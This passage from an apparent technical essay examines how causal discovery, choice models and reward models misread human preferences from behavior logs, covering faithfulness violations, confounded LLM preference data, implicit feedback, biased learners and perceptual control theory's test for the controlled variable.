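Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, think strategic behavior by users is likely to be "relatively limited," because few people will think through how such a complex system responds. They expect most users to choose the option they like best at the time. They expect much more strategic behavior from those who make or sell the content.

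Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Boutilier and colleagues call behavior strategic if it anticipates how other agents will act or react. They do not count someone who plays a track they don't prefer in order to get better ones by the same artist, if that person sees the algorithm as fixed or as trying to help. They might count someone who was resisting a platform that pushed its own choices. Cen and colleagues would call both people strategic. The label makes no difference to preference inference, because in both cases the click depends on what the person expects to see later.

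The experiment is good evidence against the idea that people's responses depend only on the content. But it can't show how many people are strategic, because it measured average effects, and opposite changes in behavior would have partly canceled out. Participants were also told what the algorithm measured, whereas users of real platforms have to guess.

The surveys count people who have tried to influence an algorithm, but the accuracy of a log depends on how many clicks those people change. If half of all users reversed one click in twenty at random, they would change only 2.5 percent of clicks. By the formula for masked answers in the section on concealment, this would shrink the covariance between taste and clicks by 5 percent. But people deliberately hide guilty pleasures, or topics they fear will take over their feed, so a log can be accurate about most of a person's tastes and badly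 wrong about a few.

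## What the violations do to preferences inferred from logs

The harm a misleading log causes depends on what an analyst infers from it. The person who protects their sleep is a good test case because their preference is given in the example.

### Three models of the same nights

This person fully makes up for early starts by going to bed earlier. Suppose three analysts have the same log of demands, bedtimes and hours slept.

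The first analyst runs the PC algorithm, which returns the graph Demands → Bedtime ← Sleep. In this graph, going to bed earlier does not affect sleep. The analyst concludes that the person can't be going to bed early in order to sleep, and drops sleep from the list of things the person wants.

The second analyst fits a choice model. Let *x* be the hours of sleep that demands take away and *c* how many hours earlier than usual the person goes to bed. A simple score for each bedtime is

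U = −(*c* − *bx*)²

where the analyst estimates *b* from the log. The estimate is 1, so the model credits the person with a taste for early nights in busy weeks.

The third analyst supposes that the person wants their usual amount of sleep and knows that each earlier hour in bed adds an hour of it. Sleep relative to the average is *c* − *x*, so the score is

U = −(*c* − *x*)²

With *b* = 1, the taste model and the goal model are the same formula, so they predict the same bedtime for every night in the log, and no number of similar nights would favor one over the other. Their predictions differ when circumstances change. The table gives each model's predictions for a day whose demands take away one hour.

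| Change | Graph from PC | Taste for early nights | Goal of usual sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late shift rules out an early night | sleep stays the same | the person misses the early night but has no use for a nap | the person is an hour short and takes a nap if they can |
| Each earlier hour in bed adds only half an hour of sleep | sleep stays the same | bedtime one hour earlier, as before | bedtime two hours earlier |
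| Thicker curtains add an hour of sleep | bedtime half an hour earlier than before | bedtime as before | bedtime an hour later than before |

The half hour in the last row comes from the wrong graph's equation for bedtime, C = X + 0.5S, in which more sleep causes earlier bedtimes.

The goal model gets all three rows right because the example assumes that this person is protecting their sleep. A real analyst would first have to think of sleep as a possible goal. The other two models' errors would matter in software that plans someone's week. Software using the PC graph would not avoid scheduling a late meeting before an early flight. With the taste model, it would try to keep the evening free, but if that failed, it would not look for a later flight.

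### Caring more weakens the correlation

Going to bed early also costs the person part of their evening. Suppose they choose *c* to minimize

*w*(*x* − *c*)² + *c*²

where *w* is the weight they put on sleep relative to evenings. The best choice is *c* = *wx*/(1 + *w*), so they make up a share *w*/(1 + *w*) of the lost sleep. With the same random slips as before, the correlation between demands and sleep depends on *w* as follows.

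| Weight on sleep, *w* | Share of lost sleep made up | Correlation of demands and sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.96 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.87 |
| 9 | 90% | −0.33 |
| 99 | 99% | −0.035 |

The correlation is strongest in people who don't care about sleep at all and almost absent in those who care most. An analyst who takes a weak correlation to mean that sleep is unimportant to someone will therefore rank people in the wrong order.

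Even with the right model, the log gives little information about the size of a large weight. With 100 nights, the margin of error on the share made up is about 4 percentage points, so an estimate of 99 percent is consistent with any weight of 19 or more.

### Errors by mechanism

Regulation, concealment and strategic behavior lead to different mistakes, and more data helps with some of them.

| Mechanism | Typical mistake | Does more of the same data help? | What else would help |
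|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | the thing a person protects looks irrelevant to them | only if compensation is imperfect | records of the compensating action, and of which event came first |
| Concealment | groups with different views look alike | no, if fear differs between groups | answers given in private |
| Strategic behavior | an action looks unrelated to its result | only if the balance is imperfect | records of what the other party did |

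When a sleeper makes up 99 percent of lost sleep, detecting the remaining correlation takes 17 years and helps the analyst little. Every pair of variables is then correlated, so PC keeps all three lines and has no independence it can use to work out their directions. The analyst has replaced a wrong graph with one that doesn't show whether bedtime affects sleep or sleep affects bedtime.

When people conceal their preferences, a larger sample can make an analyst more confident in a wrong answer. In the earlier example where 45 percent of group B's opponents lie, a survey of a million people would measure the reported gap of 2 points very precisely, but the true gap is 20. Cummings and colleagues proved that a person's privacy concerns can keep an observer from learning their ranking, even when the observer designs the menus.

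For penalty kicks between players who mix perfectly, it would help to record the goalkeeper's dive, but not to record more kicks. More use of a platform may also add almost no information. The film viewer who hid her taste for comedies got a feed that was 99 percent horror, so another thousand recommendations would include about ten comedies, and she would ignore all of them. Old data can also mislead after an algorithm changes, because people in the music player experiment gave more or fewer likes depending on what they thought the algorithm measured.

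### Ratings as a causal problem

Companies that train language models often learn a reward model from users' choices between two answers to a prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyzes this as a causal problem. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the user's choice is the outcome. The reward model has to predict what users would have chosen if they had seen other texts.

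Three assumptions are enough to make this possible:

- **Consistency.** The recorded choice is the one the user would make whenever they saw those texts.
- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing unrecorded affects both which texts a user sees and what they prefer.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of texts has some chance of appearing.

Faithfulness is not on the list, because the analyst already knows that the answers affect the choice and only has to estimate how.

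Unconfoundedness fails easily when users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialized topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices could overestimate how much everyone else likes jargon.

Confounding can also hide a preference. Suppose jargon puts everyone off, but experts see more of it and are easier to please:

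| | Answers with jargon | Approval of jargon | Approval of plain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| Beginners | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| Both groups, equal in size | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Jargon lowers approval by 20 points among both experts and non-experts, but it appears to have no effect when the groups are combined, because overall approval is 60 percent with or without it. This is a faithfulness violation. Recording who is an expert would reveal the effect, since collecting more ratings would only confirm the overall 60 percent.

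Positivity can't hold literally, since no data set contains every possible text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead require only that every combination of the *features* people care about can appear. To test what happens when some combinations are rare, they took answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They then trained reward models on data in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees.

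| Correlation in training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test on similar data would barely reveal the problem. The correlation in the full data set is 0.63, so the third row is close to what developers would face in practice. More data would eventually help here, because every combination still occurs.

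Their second experiment included a case where it would not. They used a well-known collection of conversations in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, and the two groups wrote very different prompts. Other researchers had added artificial labels showing how each answer would fare under the other objective, so they could check predictions for unfamiliar combinations of prompt type and objective. When the type of prompt completely determined the rater's objective, all three reward models scored just under 55 percent accuracy on those combinations, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy rose as the training data mixed prompts and objectives more. A model designed to ignore the type of prompt did better than a standard one, except when there was no mixing.

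All three models received the rater's objective as an input. Ordinary logs don't contain it, so real systems face a harder problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend asking users for their reasons and deliberately varying the features of answers, instead of collecting whatever ratings users happen to give.

### What a missing copy means

Most users never rate an answer, but some copy it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to learn preferences from such actions. In their model, a user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act. A user who doesn't copy an answer may therefore dislike it, or may like it but not be inclined to act.

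People are more likely to copy a fact they need than a pleasant reply in a conversation. Suppose users see 100 answers of each kind:

| Kind of answer | Liked | Copied | Not copied | Liked but not copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Conversational | 80 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

Users like the conversational answers twice as often as the other kind, but copy both kinds equally often. The kind of answer affects copying both through liking and through the habit of copying, and these two effects cancel out. A reward model that treats each missing copy as a dislike would rate the two kinds the same.

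Wang and colleagues instead estimate two probabilities for each answer, the probability *p* that the user likes it and the probability *t* that the user is disposed to act. If there is no copy, the probability that the user liked the answer anyway is

*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*)

The method counts each uncopied factual answer above as 25 percent liked and each uncopied conversational one as 75 percent liked, then updates its estimates and repeats.

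They prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if the estimated probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the log shows only how often users copy, which is *p* × *t*. A copy rate of 20 percent fits *p* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.25 as well as *p* = 0.25 and *t* = 0.8. The training objective treats the two factors symmetrically, so recording more copies doesn't reveal which is which. The analyst needs outside information, such as ratings from a few users or a limit on how much *t* can vary.

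In their experiments, the method explained 31, 52 and 79 percent of the variation in true ratings on three data sets, compared with 12, 15 and 55 percent for treating missing copies as dislikes. The best existing method came within five points of it on each data set. The advantage over treating missing copies as dislikes was greatest when few satisfied users acted. On one data set, it was about 65 points when 10 percent of them acted and 10 points when 90 percent did.

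The copies in these experiments were simulated from data sets with explicit ratings. The chance of copying depended on the true rating and not on the kind of answer, so the results don't show how well the method would work on the data in the table above. The method also assumes that a copy always means the user liked the answer, which is false for misclicks and strategic likes.

### People who are still learning what they like

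Someone new to a film service may try several genres before finding that they prefer thrillers. An analyst who treats the early choices as settled preferences would infer a taste for variety. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning what they like, without seeing how much they enjoyed each one.

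The first assumption is only that the person is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that the average amount they lose by not choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then find the best option simply by predicting that the person's latest choice is their favorite. The total loss from acting on this prediction exceeds the person's own total loss by at most a constant.

The observer can't learn the rest of the person's preferences. Suppose someone watches a thriller every night. They may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or they may like all genres equally. In both cases no other genre would please them more, so both preferences fit the log, however long it gets. The difference would matter if the service ran out of thrillers and had to recommend another genre.

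The observer can learn more from people who make mistakes in a regular way. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses better options more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(β*R*), where *R* is the value of the option and β measures how reliably they pick the best one. The difference in value between options *a* and *b* is then

(1/β) × log(Pr(*a*) / Pr(*b*))

If β is 1 and a person's choices settle at 60 percent thrillers, 30 percent comedies and 10 percent horror films, thrillers are worth 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than horror films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person's own estimates improve fast enough, the observer's average error also shrinks toward zero. More data helps in this case, but slowly for options the person rarely chooses.

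The result assumes that human error follows the Boltzmann model. If someone watches horror films 10 percent of the time because a friend insists, the formula will still convert those choices into a value for horror films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, and they leave more realistic learners for future work.

### Biased users

People can also learn the wrong thing from experience. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer can distinguish a user with a biased view of results from one who sees them correctly.

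In their model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with its own fixed chance of success, as a commuter might try different routes to work. After each attempt, the user updates their beliefs about the chosen option. They make the next choice by Thompson sampling, which means drawing one plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picking the option with the highest draw. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

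A user with a *static bias* misperceives results at a constant rate. A success registers as a success with probability *u*, and a failure registers as a success with probability *v*. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, it seems to the user to succeed with probability

ν = *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ)

In one of the simulations, *u* was 0.75 and *v* was 0.15:

| Option | Real success rate, μ | Success rate the user perceives, ν |
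|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Biechy and colleagues prove that the biased user produces exactly the same distribution of choices as an unbiased user in a different environment, where the real success rates are those in the last column. The proof goes one round at a time. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they have the same chance of picking any given option. Whichever option they pick, they have the same chance of registering a success. They therefore have the same chance of arriving at any given set of beliefs for the next round, and the argument repeats.

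No method that uses only the choices can tell these two users apart better than guessing. If a test flags 70 percent of the biased users, it also flags 70 percent of the unbiased ones. An observer who starts out thinking the two are equally likely will still think so after a million choices. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, three kinds of classifier were right 50 percent of the time, as the theorem implies.

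The harm depends on the kind of bias. The formula multiplies every difference between options by *u* − *v*. In the table this is 0.6, so the options keep their order and the user still learns to favor the best one. In another simulated case, *u* was 0.3 and *v* was 0.8, which makes *u* − *v* negative. The order reverses, so the user comes to favor the option that fails most, and an observer would conclude that this option serves the user best.

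The theorem also assumes that the observer doesn't know the real success rates. In the simulations, an observer who saw the results could tell the two users apart. Biechy and colleagues suggest that records of many users in the same environment might reveal the success rates, though this would require some limit on which environments are possible.

This is a failure of identifiability, related to unfaithfulness but distinct from it. For the sleeper, two different graphs fit the data, and an observer who assumes faithfulness picks the wrong one. The biased and unbiased users have the same graph, in which results affect perceptions, which affect beliefs, which affect choices. They differ only in the numbers attached to the arrows. This failure doesn't require any effects to cancel, and assuming faithfulness doesn't help the observer tell the two users apart.

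### Forced failures

The outlook for inferring preferences is better under some biases that depend on what the user already believes. In the paper's model of *confirmation bias*, the user always registers a success correctly, but the more they expect an option to succeed, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes.

In 4,000 simulated runs, the user began with a favorable view of an option that succeeded half the time, while another option succeeded 80 percent of the time. In 1,824 of the runs, the user got stuck on the worse option. The log from such a run would show hundreds of choices of that option, which an analyst could easily mistake for a strong preference.

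Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can identify such a user by making the favored option fail several times in a row. If a user expects the option to succeed 83 percent of the time, with as much confidence as if they had seen six earlier results, then 16 forced failures lower an unbiased user's estimate to 23 percent. A user who sees every failure as a success raises their estimate to 95 percent. The unbiased user will probably switch options, and the biased user will probably stay.

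The theorem guarantees that 260 forced failures are enough to keep the error to at most 10 percent. In simulations, 16 were enough to classify 95 percent of users correctly. A gentler version lets users choose freely and makes the option fail only when they pick it. It took 27 rounds, but unbiased users had only about 10 failures on average because they soon stopped choosing the option.

These users were so biased that, by the formula in the simulations, they would initially notice about one failure in 3,600. The test still worked when users initially noticed 8 percent of failures. At 11 percent, the gentler version hadn't reached the same accuracy after 600 rounds, although the forced version needed only 24. The researchers did not test people, but when they had a small language model play the user, it reported at most 35 percent of failures as successes, a much weaker bias than any of these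 simulated users had.

Forced failures can also fail to reveal a static bias. If *v* is 0, the user never mistakes a failure for a success, so biased and unbiased users react to forced failures in the same way and remain indistinguishable. If *v* is above 0, their reactions differ, but nobody has worked out how many failures are needed to tell them apart. It is also unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone.

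Biechy and colleagues don't propose using the test in its current form. They say that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, that fabricating results should be prohibited, and that identifying a bias doesn't correct it. A user who sticks with an option may also have good reasons that the model leaves out.

### Evidence from real logs

No published study appears to have run constraint-based discovery on records of human behavior and compared the recovered values with known ones. The claim that faithfulness violations would corrupt such values therefore rests on theory and simulation.

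The closest experiment used a computer program instead of a person. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trained a program to drive a simulated car out of a valley, then tried to infer from its behavior which variables it responded to. Two variables affected its actions, and a third was correlated with them but had no effect. The table shows how much information each variable gave about the next action, in bits, before and after taking the recent past into account.

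| Variable | Alone | Given the past |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Not a cause | 0.654 | 0.027 |

Under the PC algorithm, a variable that adds no information once the past is known is not a cause. All three values in the last column are close to zero, so the test implied that the program was responding to none of the three variables. Faithfulness had failed because the past completely determined the car's current state, which therefore added no information, and not because effects canceled.

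De Haan and colleagues observe that a constant goal causes the same problem. If a driver's destination never changes during a trip, a test for dependence can't show that it affects the driving. Their solution was to intervene, either by trying out hypotheses in the simulator or by querying the expert program for its actions. The interventions correctly identified what caused the program's actions in this task, but those causes were not things the program valued.

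Two other papers come close. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives an algorithm that provably recovers a causal graph of a system containing agents, but it needs data from interventions. *Cross-Domain Causal Preference Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2024) learns a graph that links users' attributes to their preferences. It requires every path to run from attributes to preferences, and it infers both from the data, so neither can be checked against known values.

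Researchers generally can't check inferred values against people's true values, because the true values aren't known. *MTRec* (2025) describes a system that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer how satisfied people are with what they click on. The paper states that evaluating the inferred satisfaction directly is almost impossible, because nobody has the true figures. It reports instead that average viewing time rose by about 7 percent when a short-video platform used the system. People may watch longer because they are more satisfied or because the videos are harder to put down. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by assigning the goal themselves, for example by paying volunteers to keep some quantity steady and then checking whether a discovery algorithm finds that they care about it.

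## Inferring a goal from what a person holds steady

Since the 1970s, researchers have run a version of this experiment in which people hold a mark still on a screen and the researchers work out from the data which mark it was. A discovery algorithm deletes a link when it finds no correlation, but these researchers start with an influence that they know should move something. If that thing doesn't move, they suspect that the person is holding it steady.

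The test for the controlled variable is a method for inferring a person's goal from what they hold steady. It comes from William Powers's perceptual control theory, which holds that people act to keep their perceptions close to values they set internally.

### The test for the controlled variable

The six steps below condense the nine in Powers (1979), *The Nature of Robots*. The example, about how close people stand to each other, is from Marken (2014), *Doing Research on Purpose*.

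1. **Guess a variable.** Perhaps a guest at a party is keeping a certain distance from other people.
2. **Disturb it.** The experimenter steps half a meter toward the guest.
3. **Compare the expected change with the actual one.** If the gap shrinks by half a meter, the guest isn't controlling it.
4. **Look for the action that opposes the disturbance.** The guest steps back about as far as the experimenter steps forward.
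5. **Check that the person has to perceive the variable.** A guest who can't see or hear anyone approaching should stop stepping back.
6. **Revise the guess.** If a step fails, try another variable, such as distance from the loudspeakers.

For the third step, Powers (1995, *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*) requires the actual effect to be at most a tenth of the predicted effect.

Powers explains the fifth step with an imaginary statue that stays upright when someone pushes it, because its base tilts against every push. The experimenter suspects a nearby light sensor and covers it. This turns on the floodlights, but the statue still resists pushes. The experimenter then finds gauges in the base that measure where the statue's weight rests, and disconnects them. Now a push tilts the statue. The mechanism was controlling the position of the weight, and the statue stayed upright as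 a result.

The obvious guess about a goal may be wrong. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, suggests that a beaver building a dam may be trying to silence running water. An experimenter could play the sound through a loudspeaker and see whether the beaver piles material around the speaker until the noise stops. Nobody has run the full test on dam building, though observations suggest that beavers may control the noise.

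### Expected and observed variance

Marken's online demonstration *Nature of Control* (2014) measures control by dividing the variation expected if the person did nothing by the variation observed. A ratio of 1 means no control, and a much larger ratio means good control.

For the person who protects their sleep, demands have a variance of 1, and noise and other disturbances add 0.04. If bedtime never changed, sleep would have a variance of 1.04. Its actual variance is 0.08, so the ratio is 1.04 / 0.08 = 13. Sleep typically varies by 17 minutes instead of 61. The table shows the ratio for people who make up different shares of their lost sleep.

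| Share made up | Correlation of demands and sleep | Expected / observed variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| 50% | −0.87 | 3.2 |
| 90% | −0.33 | 11.6 |
| 99% | −0.035 | 13.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 13.0 |

As the correlation disappears, the ratio rises. Random slips keep it from going above 13, so an analyst can't easily use it to tell 90 percent compensation from 99 percent. But telling strong compensation from none takes very few nights. If the analyst knows the expected variance, five nights give about a 94 percent chance of detecting that this person's sleep varies less than expected. The PC algorithm needed about 400 nights to have a good chance of finding the link between bedtime and sleep.

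The five-night test is so efficient because the analyst already knows that an hour of demands would take away an hour of sleep. PC was meant to learn this from the data. Without that knowledge, a variable that someone protects looks the same as one that the disturbance never affects.

The analyst doesn't need to know how much sleep the person wants. In his demonstration, Marken invites people to hold the cursor an inch to the right of the target. Their average distance from the target then suggests poor control, but the variance ratio stays high. Someone who aims for six hours of sleep can have the same ratio as someone who aims for eight.

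### Tracking experiments

Powers put three cursors on a screen, each pushed left and right by its own slow disturbance. One handle moved all three. He asked people to pick a cursor and hold it still for about a minute. The handle's correlation with the chosen cursor's disturbance was typically 0.995 in magnitude, while its correlation with the cursor was about 0.1, even though people could see the cursor and not the disturbance. In Marken's online version, the cursor is nearly uncorrelated with the disturbance.

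Powers's two figures imply that the chosen cursor had about a hundredth of the variance it would have had with the handle untouched. The other two cursors would vary more than with the handle untouched, because moving it adds the chosen cursor's disturbance to theirs. If the three disturbances are unrelated and equally large, the variance ratio is about 100 for the chosen cursor and 0.5 for each of the others.

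A 2013 paper reprinted in Marken's book compared two explanations of how people do this, using a typical run by one participant. The cursor strayed from its target by about 1 percent of its possible range. A model in which the cursor's position directly determined the hand's position explained 5 percent of the variation in hand movements, or 12 percent after allowing for a delay. A feedback control model explained 99 percent. The 99 percent result is good evidence that the person was canceling the disturbance but weaker evidence of how they did it, because anything that held the cursor still would have to make nearly the same movements.

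In *Stimulus-Response vs. Control* (Marken, 2014), the same disturbance occurs twice in a one-minute run. People's hand movements in the two halves correlate at about 0.99, while the cursor traces usually correlate near zero and rarely above 0.3. When people close their eyes for the second half and try to repeat the movements from memory, the movements no longer match and the cursor wanders far from the target, so memory doesn't explain the match when their eyes are open.

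People can make nearly the same hand movements twice while seeing different cursor movements. The cursor's position is the disturbance plus the hand's position, and the disturbance is the same both times, so the two cursor traces differ by exactly as much as the two hand traces do. If the hand's variance is 100 times the cursor's and the cursor traces are unrelated, the correlation between the hand traces is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. The differences are tiny compared with the hand's movements but as large as the cursor's. The cursor guides the hand, as Marken says, but through errors too small and irregular to show up as a correlation.

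Marken also wrote a program that infers intentions from missing correlations. A person moves three cartoon figures with one mouse but tries to guide only one of them. A separate disturbance pushes each figure. The program calculates the correlation between each figure's position and its disturbance, and picks the figure whose correlation is clearly the lowest.

Six people tried to identify the figure by watching Marken move it, with 20 trials each. Four did no better than guessing, and two were right about 65 percent of the time. The experiment shows that people are bad at this task, but Marken doesn't report the program's accuracy, so we can't tell how much better the program is.

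### From a steady variable to a preference

If disturbances change a variable much less than expected because the person's actions counteract them, the missing correlation between the disturbances and the variable is evidence that the variable matters to that person. A behavior log can provide data on disturbances if it includes events the person didn't choose, such as early starts.

Without disturbances, goal-directed behavior can look like habit. In another of Marken's experiments, people moved a cursor to an upper mark when it turned blue and to a lower mark when it turned yellow. A model in which color triggered a fixed movement and a model in which people aimed for the correct mark each explained 91 percent of the variation in mouse movements. When Marken added a disturbance that pushed the cursor around, the fixed-movement model explained 47 percent and the goal model explained 87 percent.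 A disturbance could distinguish between the taste and goal models of the sleeper in the same way.

The size of a person's response is a poor measure of how much they care. Marken gives the example of a cyclist who brakes for a pedestrian. The cyclist has to squeeze the brakes harder when the road is wet, so an observer who didn't know about the rain might think the cyclist had become more anxious to stop.

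### Other reasons for steadiness

Things can also stay in place without anyone controlling them. If an iron rod supported the back of Powers's statue, the statue would resist a push without any mechanism to keep it upright. The variance ratio would be high only because the experimenter had predicted the effect of the push without knowing about the rod. Kennaway makes a similar point about a nail, which holds an object still without being a control system. In a behavior log, a tenant's housing costs may stay the same while market rents rise, because the lease fixes them.

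The opposing action may also come from someone else. A child's bedtime may be steady because a parent enforces it, in which case the steadiness reflects the parent's goal. An opposing change can also occur without any goal, as when the falling water level in the bathtub example restores the outflow. The test therefore also requires evidence that the person perceives the variable and acts on it.

A single failure to respond to a disturbance doesn't rule out a goal, because the disturbance may be too large for the person to oppose. An experimenter who tested smokers with only the weakest brand of cigarette, for example, might conclude that they don't regulate nicotine much. People also let one goal give way to another. Marken points out that how close someone wants to be to another person depends on whether they hope to work for that person or marry them.

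The experimenter may also have picked a proxy, a variable that usually moves with the one the person controls. In a third experiment by Marken, two people kept a cursor level with a target some distance to its side. A model that controlled the angle between cursor and target fit their behavior better than one that controlled the vertical gap, the more obvious candidate. The angle model also explained why people tracked less accurately when the cursor and target were farther apart.

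Research on catching shows how a new disturbance can rule out a plausible guess about the goal. One theory was that people chasing a ball run so that it appears to move in a straight line. Shaffer and colleagues tested this with dogs chasing Frisbees, which fly irregularly. The dogs did not keep the Frisbee's apparent path straight, so that can't have been what they were controlling. In a later study with toy helicopters, a model in which pursuers control the target's apparent speed explained 93 percent of the variation in their movements, compared with 75 percent for a model in which they control its apparent acceleration.

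Someone who protects their sleep might be trying to keep their sleep tracker's score steady. If the tracker began to undercount by half an hour and they went to bed earlier, even though they felt as rested as before, the score would be the more likely goal. Abstract goals are harder to test. Marken suggests that calling someone a liar might disturb the perceived honesty of a conversation, but there is no obvious way to measure how much the perceived honesty changes.

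### Controllers that let their variables vary

Weinberger (2025) argues in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that it is a mistake to think of control as keeping a variable constant. His main example is again the Watt governor. Engineers usually describe it as keeping a steam engine's speed constant, but the equations show that the engine settles at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load. The engine's speed determines the angle of the governor's arms, which sets the steam valve, so the valve can stay open wider only if the engine runs more slowly.

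The governor is a proportional controller, meaning its response is proportional to the current error. Some error must remain to keep the response going. An integral controller, such as a car's cruise control, also adds up past errors, so it can return to exactly the chosen speed. Kennaway's simulated controller is an integral controller.

This difference affects which evidence of control an analyst should look for. Suppose a person's response is always nine times the remaining error. A disturbance of 10 units then moves the variable by 1 unit, because the response cancels the other 9. The variance ratio is 100, but without noise the correlation between disturbance and variable is 1. Marken's program would miss this controller because it tests for a low correlation. The variance ratio would detect the controller, but would not distinguish it from a ball in a bowl, which also moves in proportion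 to the force on it. To tell them apart, an analyst has to look for an action guided by perception.

The average value of a steady variable may also differ from the value the person wants. If demands take away two hours of sleep on a typical night and the person makes up 90 percent of the loss, they will average 12 minutes less sleep than they would like. Weinberger notes that nothing inside the governor corresponds to a desired speed.

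He thinks the governor's more important function is to match the supply of steam to the load. He makes a similar point about body temperature and blood pressure, which change over the day as the body's needs change. In the same way, an athlete may deliberately sleep longer after hard training. Hours of sleep would then vary a lot, but the relation between training and sleep would stay steady.

The test can accommodate this. Powers's participants could keep two cursors level with each other while both moved, and his 1995 tutorial allows for people who make a variable follow a changing pattern. Weinberger's argument counts against the shortcut of treating whatever varies least in a log as the person's goal.

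### Regulating something without valuing it

Even if a variable passes every step, the person may not value it on reflection. The smokers in the 1983 nicotine study wanted to quit but still seemed to regulate their nicotine intake. An assistant that inferred their goals from what they held steady would help them maintain their supply of nicotine.

In Powers's theory, goals form a hierarchy in which higher goals work by changing the reference values of lower ones. A smoker's wish to quit might therefore show up as attempts to lower their nicotine intake, such as buying patches or avoiding friends who smoke. Those attempts are evidence of what the smoker wants, but someone might also cut down only because a partner insists, so the analyst would have to ask which goal the smoker endorses.

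The test also misses things that people value but can't control. A woman may care more about her father's health than about the temperature of her living room, but she can adjust only the temperature. His health will vary as much as if she did nothing, so its variance ratio will be about 1.

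## Ways to recover the hidden structure

The test for the controlled variable starts from an influence that the analyst already understands. An analyst who doesn't know the causal structure in advance has to learn it some other way. The easiest methods change only the algorithm's assumptions. Others rely on information in the data that PC doesn't use, and the most demanding require experiments.

### Weaker forms of faithfulness

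PC relies on adjacency-faithfulness when it deletes lines and on orientation-faithfulness when it draws arrowheads. In *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2012) pointed out that an analyst who assumes adjacency-faithfulness can test orientation-faithfulness instead of assuming it. Their algorithm, conservative PC, runs this test on every triple A – B – C with no line between A and C. PC looks only at the one set it recorded as making A and C independent, while conservative PC searches the neighbors of A and the neighbors of C for every such set.

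- If all of these sets lack B, then B is a collider.
- If all of them contain B, then B is not a collider.
- If some contain B and others lack it, the triple is ambiguous, and the algorithm draws no arrowheads at B.

When the clotting chemical in Hesslow's example is recorded, conservative PC detects the conflict and marks the triple Pill – Pregnancy – Thrombosis as ambiguous.

Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer (2016), in *Weakening faithfulness*, simulated this kind of graph, with two two-step paths that cancel exactly. They generated 100 models and drew 50 samples of 5,000 observations from each. 49 percent of PC's arrows were correct, compared with 99 percent for conservative PC. But conservative PC often marks too many triples as ambiguous to be informative. A compromise is to follow the majority of the sets unless the split is close.

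Conservative PC can't restore a line that PC has wrongly deleted. Zhalama and colleagues tested this with a direct effect that cancels a three-step path, and PC missed the direct effect in 99 percent of trials. In 68 percent of trials, greedy equivalence search, which scores whole graphs by fit and simplicity, recovered everything that correlations can reveal. Greedy equivalence search helps with the person who protects their sleep, provided the log includes time in bed as a step between bedtime and sleep. No simpler graph then fits the data, so with enough nights the search should find that demands and time in bed both affect sleep.

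Without that extra measurement, the sleeper's three variables form a triangle, and the weaker assumptions fail too. Triangle-faithfulness, which Zhang and Spirtes introduced, applies the rule for orientation-faithfulness to triples in which all three variables are directly connected. An analyst who assumes it, along with the Markov condition and minimality, can in principle test the rest of faithfulness. But the sleeper violates triangle-faithfulness. Bedtime is not a collider between demands and sleep, so the assumption requires demands and sleep to be dependent given any set that lacks bedtime, yet they are independent given the empty set. No other set makes them independent, so conservative PC detects no conflict and outputs the same wrong graph as PC.

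Spirtes and Zhang deal with near-violations by using a stricter version of faithfulness, called k-triangle-faithfulness. It requires each relevant correlation in a triangle to be at least a fraction *k* of the direct effect. A single sample size can then keep the chance of a large error low for every model the assumption allows. For a sleeper who makes up 99 percent of lost sleep, the direct effect is −1 and the correlation is −0.035, so the assumption holds only if *k* is 0.035 or less.

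These assumptions concern graphs without loops, so they do not cover feedback loops. Kennaway still checked triangle-faithfulness for a controller whose reference value varies. The error, the output and the controlled variable form a closed triangle, and the assumption would require 12 correlations among them to be nonzero, but six were zero.

### Patterns among three variables

When a reader tosses a coin to decide which newspaper to buy, or a penalty taker mixes perfectly, every pair of variables is independent but the three together are dependent. Marx and colleagues propose 2-adjacency faithfulness, an assumption that allows this. It requires that, for every arrow, either the cause and effect are dependent whatever else one conditions on, or they belong to a triple in which each pair is dependent given the third variable, whatever else one conditions on.

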